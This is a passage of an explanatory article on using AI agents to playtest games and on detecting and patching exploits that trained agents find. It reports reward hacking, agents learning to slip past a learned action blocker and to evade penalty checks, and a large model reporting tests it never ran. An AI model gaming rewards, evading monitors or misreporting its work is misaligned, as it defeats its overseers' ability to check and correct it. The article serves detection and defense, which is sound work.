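Newer models raise fewer false alarms in a test by the game company Riot Games. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) used an unpublished role-playing game so that the models couldn't have read a guide to it. The researchers prepared 48 quests or groups of quests, each in two versions, one clean and one with a planted bug. The bugs ranged from missing characters to an item that appeared 0.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The models had to finish the quests and report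 anything unexpected.

| Model | Planted bugs found, out of 48 | Other real bugs found | Reports made | False reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 3 | 36 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 10 | 74 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 11 | 67 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 10 | 56 | 6 |

Another language model with access to the game's code and the list of planted bugs judged the reports, so these counts depend partly on its accuracy. Even the best models missed 17 planted bugs.

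These agents play mainly through commands such as "talk to this character" and "go to this place", while other software works out the movement. This makes them cheap to run, with a median cost of 69 cents for a small model to play through the whole game, skipping the fights. But it also makes them unlikely to find tricks that depend on exact movement, such as pushing a ramp through a wall at the right angle. An agent trained by trial and error on the game's real controls is better suited to finding those.

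### Spotting glitches by sight

A vision model can check for visible faults without access to the game's internal data. *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA* (Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues at Sony, 2026) tested six models on clipping, in which solid objects visibly pass into each other. The researchers switched off collisions for some objects, and an exploring agent collected the pictures. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, noticed 82 percent of the clipping. Its warnings were right 68 percent of the time when the normal pictures were chosen at random, and 57.5 percent of the time when they were confusing ones, such as a character standing close to a wall.

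Half the pictures in each test contained clipping, so the warnings look more reliable than they would be in a nearly finished game, where clipping is rarer. On the random selection, the model wrongly flagged about 39 percent of the normal pictures. If only one picture in 100 contained clipping, the model would flag about 3,900 pictures out of 10,000, and 82 of those would contain clipping. People would still avoid checking about 60 percent of the pictures, which fits Celemin and colleagues' advice to use such models as a first filter before human review.

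Results on recorded play are similarly mixed. In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (2026), a general-purpose model checked 100 gameplay videos, and half of its warnings were correct. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) tests whether models can describe a glitch and identify when it happens, and reports that current models struggle.

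A still picture can't show that a solid-looking fence lets people through, so someone has to walk into it to find out. *WorldAuditBench* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets models move around 3D worlds, with one planted fault in each of 213 tasks. The best model found 42.3 percent of the faults, while people found 83.4 percent. For faults that depend on touching or moving things, including walls without collision, the same model found 29.3 percent and people found 81.3 percent. The models received a hint about the type of fault, which a tester of a new game wouldn't have.

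Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, raised the overall figure to 55.9 percent by having six copies of a small model explore and test each world while a large model reviews what they recorded. A single small model took the actions needed to expose 65.7 percent of the faults but correctly reported only 19 percent of those. The large model was much better at recognizing faults. On its own it did about as well as the combined system, but it cost $3.22 per task instead of $0.69.

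The gain from extra explorers was smaller than their number suggests. If each had an independent 65.7 percent chance of exposing any given fault, six would expose it 99.8 percent of the time, by the formula

1 − (1 − 0.657)<sup>6</sup>

Together they exposed 88.3 percent. Copies of one model tend to miss the same faults, just as repeated training runs in *NHL 26* kept finding the same two shots. RAID's approach might also help here, by rewarding each new explorer only for checks that earlier ones hadn't made.

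Yang and colleagues also used the game engine's records to check the large model's work on training examples for the small one. Some of the large model's reports described tests that never happened, such as walking through an object it had only walked past. For missing collisions, only 11 percent of its attempts passed the check.

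## Detecting an exploit in a trained agent and patching it

Studios that train agents as testers expect them to find exploits, but in an ordinary training run nobody is looking for one, and the first sign is often a rising score. Dharna and colleagues report that the StarCraft II researchers discovered the handover to the built-in AI only when they looked at what their agents were doing.

### Choosing which matches to watch

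Watching replays is the most general detection method because a person can recognize behavior that nobody thought to measure. However, finding a rare exploit can require watching many matches. If an agent uses an exploit in 2 percent of its matches, a developer who watches 30 random ones has a 55 percent chance of missing it.

It helps to choose which matches to inspect. Bista recommends logging each part of the reward separately, along with measures of success that the reward omits, and then examining the episodes with the highest reward. Episodes that score well on the reward but badly on the other measures deserve attention first. Such a log would expose shield farming but not the handover, because the agents' side did win in the handover.

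Software can help decide which replays to watch. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran automatic detectors for six predefined kinds of misbehavior over 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. More than one in five of the detectors' warnings were false, and they missed almost one case in five, so an agent that triggers no warnings may still be using an exploit.

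### Logging quantities with known limits

Some quantities can't pass a certain value if the simulator is working. Bista gives code that checks such limits, called invariants, in a simulated drone network: a battery holds between 0 and 100 percent of its charge, and the drones can't serve more users than exist. In a game, useful checks include:

- the speed of each player and object;
- the position of each player and object relative to the edge of the field;
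- the energy of each body, compared with what the agents and gravity could have supplied;
- the time each agent spends outside the area where the wrapper controls it.

In hide-and-seek, a position check would have caught the first ramp to go through a wall. In StarCraft II, a timer tracking time out of bounds would have exposed the handover. Box surfing would probably have passed all four checks, because the agent supplied the force and the game allowed it to. Invariants are good at detecting when an engine breaks its own rules, but not when the designers forgot to write a rule.

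A simple limit also raises false alarms when something legal can exceed it. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SimuGuard, a program that monitors simulated robot tests. SimuGuard looks for an object that has just touched something, is moving faster than 0.5 meters per second and has changed velocity sharply within a single 4-millisecond step. An object that has fallen 20 centimeters can reach about 2 meters per second, so to avoid false alarms, SimuGuard ignores it unless it is moving at least 1.5 times that speed. It also ignores an object that the robot moved indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot pushed.

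In one test, a can that a robot had correctly placed in a basket jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second in one step and flew out. The bug undid the robot's work, so it wasn't an exploit, but the check that caught it should also catch an agent that launches objects on purpose. In one simulator, this monitoring added 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing to every 4-millisecond step, so a developer would probably run it on only a sample of matches.

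### Reproducing the move

A developer can't tell from one strange replay whether the simulator is at fault. Bista suggests first checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the anomaly. To investigate the ramp trick, a developer could write a script that pushes a ramp into a corner at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, in half-degree steps, and records where the ramp ends up. If the ramp leaves the field at 31 to 33 degrees, the developer knows that the flaw is real and which angles trigger it.

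Bista also advises running simple scripts before training, including one that does nothing and one that deliberately plays badly. If any of them gets an impossible result, the environment has a bug. A script that only walked to the edge of the map could have exposed the StarCraft handover before any agent learned it.

Some moves depend on such exact contact that a script can't easily repeat them, so the developer needs to replay the recorded actions. Starting the replay from a state saved just before the event may not work. Zhou and colleagues found that the physics engine PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies are touching, and that the restored motion drifts by millimeters to centimeters. SimuGuard therefore rebuilds the scene from its original random seed and repeats every action from the first step, which reproduces the episode bit for bit.

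### Changing one thing and playing again

With an exact replay, a developer can change one setting and see whether the result changes. Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart. In one task, a robot model had failed 21 episodes in which the can flew out, and 18 of them succeeded when replayed with the limit. The robot's actions were the same, so the way PhysX separated the bodies must have caused those 18 failures.

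The time step is another useful setting to change, especially when the suspected exploit involves collisions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes simulated creatures that evolved very small bodies because the simulator then took longer time steps. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between two collision checks, and the engine pushed them upward to correct the overlap. A shorter step should weaken or eliminate a trick like this.

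The developer can replay the recorded actions or let the policy choose new ones. Replaying them is better for finding the cause, but the later actions may no longer make sense once the game diverges from the recording. Letting the policy choose is better for measuring how much it depends on the exploit.

A lower score after the change isn't proof of an exploit, because honest policies can also fail under unfamiliar physics. In *PolySim* (2025), a study of simulated humanoid robots, a policy that always succeeded in one unfamiliar engine succeeded only 10 percent of the time in another, MuJoCo. The developer therefore needs a comparison policy that doesn't use the suspected trick:

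loss due to the exploit ≈ suspect's loss − comparison policy's loss

If the suspect's score falls from 12 to 6 and the comparison policy's from 10 to 9, the exploit accounts for about 5 points. In a game between two teams, the opponents should be the same fixed agents throughout and should not use the exploit. If they do use it, both sides lose it, and the win rate may not change.

### A monitor for the Quake speed boost

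Quake III's own records would not reveal the speed boost. The damage function in Debian's copy of the code keeps totals of the damage and knockback each player has received, but it updates them after checking whether the shooter and target are teammates. With friendly fire off, it stops at that check, so a push from a teammate never enters the totals. A monitor has to run earlier, just after the function calculates the push:

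```
def check_push(shooter, target, push, old_velocity):
    if shooter is target or shooter.team != target.team:
        return                      # own rocket, or enemy fire
    speed = length(old_velocity)
    if speed == 0:
        return                      # no direction of travel
    gain = dot(push, old_velocity) / speed
    if gain > 100:
        record(shooter, target, gain, target.has_flag)
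```

The line beginning with "gain" calculates how much of the push is in the direction the target was already running. The table compares this monitor with a simple alarm that goes off whenever a player exceeds 400 units per second. As before, a normal run is 320 units per second and a full hit adds 500.

| What happens | Speed alarm | Push monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A teammate shoots a runner from directly behind | Yes, at 820 | Yes, gain of 500 |
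| A weaker shot adds 150 to a runner who has slowed to 200 | No, at 350 | Yes, gain of 150 |
| A player strafe jumps | Yes, at up to 640 | No |
| An opponent shoots a runner from behind | Yes, at 820 | No |
| A runner crosses a teammate's line of fire and takes a hit from 30 degrees off directly behind | Yes, at 793 | Yes, gain of 433 |
| A teammate shoots a standing player toward home | Yes, at 500 | No |
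| A teammate shoots a runner sideways around a corner | Yes, at 594 | No |

The speed alarm flags strafe jumping and hits from opponents, which are both legal, and it would also flag many rocket jumps. The push monitor flags none of these, but it misses useful boosts that start a standing player moving or turn a runner around a corner. Measuring the push along the shortest route home would catch both kinds of boost, but would require a map of the maze.

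The push monitor also picks up accidental hits. A shooter may have aimed at an opponent when a teammate ran into the line of fire, so the developer can check whether any opponent was in view. Accidents should be about as common whether or not the teammate has the flag, after allowing for how often the two players are close. If an agent hits flag carriers from behind eight times as often as other teammates, it has probably learned to do so. The developer can then switch off pushes between teammates and compare the number of captures with and without them against the same opponents.

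Logging how long each boost lasts would also be useful. *Groundboosting in the code*, a page on a Quake III community wiki, explains that a player who takes a hit slides without ground friction until the knockback timer runs out. This supports the idea that a runner keeps the whole push for that time, though the page's author invites corrections. The page describes the effect as a bug and says it should also work when another player fires the shot, which it calls "teamtricking".

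### Seven ways to patch an exploit

Once developers understand an exploit, they can choose among several repairs.

| Patch | What it removes | What it costs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the engine or rule | The flaw | Programming time, and perhaps legal moves that rely on the same code | The correction is too broad or too narrow |
| Close the area | Access to the place where the flaw works | Part of the map | The same flaw exists elsewhere |
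| Fix the wrapper | A gap between the game and the training program | Usually little, but older results may no longer be comparable | Another gap remains |
| Add a penalty | The reason to use the exploit | Tuning, and lost reward for honest play | It is the wrong size, or agents learn to avoid triggering it |
| Block actions | Particular moves | Honest moves that look similar | Agents find a version the blocker doesn't recognize |
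| Randomize the physics | Exploits that need exact conditions | Slower learning and often more cautious play | The exploit works under all the conditions |
| Leave it in | Nothing | Results that partly depend on the flaw | Play drifts further from the intended task |

When developers can find the cause of an exploit, fixing it is usually best. Zhou and colleagues traced the flying cans to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision code, which made the engine report overlaps of about 2 centimeters between objects that weren't touching. With a smaller threshold, the robot model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and no object flew out.

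A broader repair did more harm. When Zhou and colleagues applied the speed limit on separating bodies throughout new episodes, success reached 100 percent on two bowl-stacking tasks. But on a task of putting an object in a basket, success fell from 87.5 to 50 percent for one model and from 95 to 45.5 percent for another. The limit probably interfered with ordinary contacts that the task needed.

Fixing one exploit may also take several changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that, to stop small creatures from bouncing off the ground, their developers increased damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

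Closing off an area works well when a flaw can be exploited in only one place, such as a hole in a particular wall. The walls around the hide-and-seek field were a similar repair. The new boundary logic in StarCraft II is a wrapper fix. Leaving an exploit in makes sense when opponents can counter it, as with box surfing, or when players have come to value it, as with strafe jumping. Developers should then report the exploit so that nobody mistakes the score for a measure of ordinary play.

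### How large a penalty must be

A penalty leaves the flaw in place and tries to make it unprofitable. Let G be the extra reward an agent gets from the exploit compared with the best honest play, q the chance that using the exploit triggers the penalty, and P the size of the penalty. The exploit stops paying when

q × P > G, or P > G / q

In the crate-carrying game, delivery with the bug scored 12 and careful delivery scored 10. The bug itself added 5 points, but an agent that gives it up can switch to careful delivery and lose only 2, so G is 2. If a check catches one use in four, the penalty must be more than 8 points to make careful delivery score higher on average.

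The penalty must be larger if it arrives late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps after the gain counts for only 0.37 of its size, so it must be more than about 22. The penalty must also be larger if it applies only once per match. If the agent can use the bug ten times for 2 extra points each, the check will catch it at least once in 94 percent of matches, so the penalty must be more than about 21 to outweigh the 20 points gained. Applying the penalty every time the check catches the agent avoids this second increase.

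False alarms also matter. If honest play triggers the penalty with chance f, the condition becomes

(q − f) × P > G

There is an upper limit too, because an agent must still earn more by playing honestly than by doing nothing. If honest play is worth H more than doing nothing, then f × P must be less than H. In the crate game H is 10, which gives these ranges when q is 25 percent:

| Chance that honest play triggers the penalty | Penalty must be more than | And less than |
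| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 percent | 8 | No limit |
| 5 percent | 10 | 200 |
| 20 percent | 40 | 50 |
| 25 percent or more | No penalty works | – |

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a walking policy that trained inside a neural network and lost reward when parts of the network predicted different outcomes. The penalty outweighed any reward the policy could get by walking, so the policy learned to end the episode at once. Over 2,000 training updates, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to 1.

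The calculation also treats q as fixed, but training rewards agents for lowering it. If they learn to use the bug in a way that the check catches only one time in 20, the necessary penalty rises from 8 to 40.

Even a large penalty may not stop an exploit permanently. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) penalized agents in the table-tennis game *Pong* for moving their paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The penalty was larger than anything the agents could earn in an episode, yet they never completely stopped. This was probably because of forgetting. Once an agent avoids a mistake, its recent experience contains few examples of the penalty, and with further training it can forget to avoid the mistake.

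To test this, the researchers measured how often an agent tried the forbidden move while a program blocked it. The agent tried about 12 times per 1,000 episodes while still learning and 3 times with learning off. When it also always took its most likely action, the rate fell from 79 per 1,000 to zero. These results are strong evidence for forgetting, at least in this game, and a reason to keep checking for an exploit long after agents seem to have given it up.

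### Blocking actions in Road Runner

Blocking prevents an exploit even when the agent still attempts it. Saunders and colleagues tried this in *Road Runner*, where players collect birdseed while a coyote chases them. In a known exploit, agents died at the right moment on the first level so that they could repeat part of it, which earned them more points than playing the harder second level.

The researchers treated any death on the first level as forbidden. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and replaced dangerous actions with safe ones. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

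The blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker didn't stop it, probably because its training data included few examples of that position. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no blocker. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as a random search for inputs that the blocker misclassifies. This is a problem for any learned filter that stays fixed while the agent keeps learning.

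They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The agent's death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. Without a blocker, it had been one in 200.

Blocking succeeded completely in *Pong*, where the forbidden area was simple. The blocker even stopped an agent that had trained to enter that area. A developer who can define the forbidden move this precisely may not need a neural network, since a line of code could block it.

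Human labor is the main cost. The time needed to collect examples is

time per frame × frames watched per forbidden action × examples needed

For *Pong*, collecting the examples took 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the area, forbidden actions became so rare that collecting the same examples would have taken 110 days. Collecting examples is therefore faster while the agent still uses the exploit often, before any penalty discourages it.

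Blocking can also corrupt the training data. If an agent chooses to fire and the blocker makes it walk instead, the log should record both actions. Otherwise, Bista warns, training may credit firing with the results of walking.

### Randomizing the physics

Changing friction, weights or the time step from match to match makes exploits that need exact conditions less reliable. Suppose the ramp trick works in 30 percent of the settings, gaining 40 points when it works and wasting 20 points' worth of time when it fails. Its average value is 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 20 = −2, so an agent that can't tell the settings apart should give it up. But if the agent can recognize the settings early in the match, it would try the trick only when it works and gain 12 points on average.

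Randomization does little against an exploit that works under every setting. Box surfing works whenever the agent's force on itself is greater than the friction under the box, so moderate changes to friction would only change how fast the seeker travels.

Recent results also suggest that varying the settings of one engine leaves that engine's own errors in place. In a test of one humanoid motion, *PolySim* compared policies by their success in MuJoCo, which none of them had trained on:

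| Training | Success in MuJoCo |
| --- | --- |
| Isaac Gym with randomized physics | 10 percent |
| Isaac Sim with randomized physics | 10 percent |
| Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim together | 10 percent |
| Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together | 100 percent |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, which may explain why combining them didn't help. Genesis uses different physics code, so a policy that has to work in both Genesis and a PhysX simulator is less able to rely on a peculiarity of either. Each round of training took only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer than in the slowest simulator alone, but developers have to build the task in every simulator. The experiment measured whether movements carried over to another engine, not whether agents gave up exploits, so it is only indirect evidence that training in several engines helps remove them.

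### What happens to the trained agent

After a patch, developers have an agent that learned to play a slightly different game. They can train a new one from scratch, which removes old habits but takes the most compute. Continuing to train the old one takes less, but may leave it with a style of play that made sense only with the exploit. For example, a Quake agent that had learned to follow the flag carrier in order to shoot him might keep following him after a patch removed the push from its shots.

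OpenAI Five is the best-documented example of continued training. Berner and colleagues performed more than twenty "surgeries" in ten months, about one every two weeks. Many followed new versions of Dota 2 or added information the agents could observe, and one adapted the agents to playing with a single courier.

When a change adds an input to the neural network, surgery gives that input a weight of zero. Suppose part of the network calculates 2a + 3b. With a new input c, it calculates 2a + 3b + 0c, which gives the same answer. The agent starts with all its old skill, and training can then change the zero to a more useful value. For the first few hours, the developers also kept the network's weights fixed while the training system adjusted.

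A changed rule is harder because the agents' old behavior may no longer be good. Where possible, Berner and colleagues introduced the change gradually, raising the share of training games that used it from 0 to 100 percent. If the agents' skill fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly. The team learned the value of this when they let the agents decide when to use buyback, which revives a dead hero for gold. The agents used it badly at first, and when the change came all at once, they began adapting their whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback.

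When a patch is introduced gradually, the old version of the game keeps rewarding the exploit until the change is complete. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against past versions of itself, so surgery had to convert those versions too. Any that relied on a patched exploit would be weaker, so a high win rate against them would mean little.

OpenAI later trained a new agent, called Rerun, entirely on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. The developers roughly estimated that restarting after every surgery would have taken 40 months, so surgery was sensible while the game kept changing. The comparison doesn't prove that old habits held OpenAI Five back, because Rerun also benefited from what the developers had learned about training. Still, the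 result is a good reason to train from scratch once the patches are finished.

### Why old exploits return and new ones appear

A repaired exploit can come back when someone changes the code. Shield farming, for example, returned in a different form in SMAClite. Developers can guard against this with regression tests, which check for old failures after every change.

A good regression test tries many variations of the old exploit. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, without a robot, and counted how often PhysX threw it out:

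| Limit on separation speed | Positions in which the can flew out |
| --- | --- |
| Original settings | 91 percent |
| 1 meter per second | 65 percent |
| 0.1 meters per second | 0 percent |

The 1-meter limit left most of the problem in place, but a test from only one position would have had about a one in three chance of approving it. The researchers also checked that their smaller collision threshold removed 20 false contacts without changing the depth of four real ones. In Quake, a similar test would confirm that teammates could no longer push each other but players could still rocket jump.

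Passing these tests doesn't mean the game is free of exploits. Suppose the best strategies in a game are one exploit worth 12 points, another worth 11, and honest play worth 10. Training favors the first exploit, so agents may hardly ever use the second. When developers patch the first, training moves to the second. Honest play becomes the best choice only after they have patched both.

A patch can also introduce a new flaw, because agents may find a way to exploit the penalty or boundary it adds. The developer should therefore monitor the score as well as the old exploit. If a patch removes a trick worth 2 points and the agents soon recover those points, they may have become better players or found another exploit, and the developer has to watch their matches to find out which. Developers should do the same after they improve training. Earlier agents could have used the hallucinated Oracle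 in *NetHack* but never found it, and Dharna and colleagues conclude that developers should never assume an environment has no exploits left.
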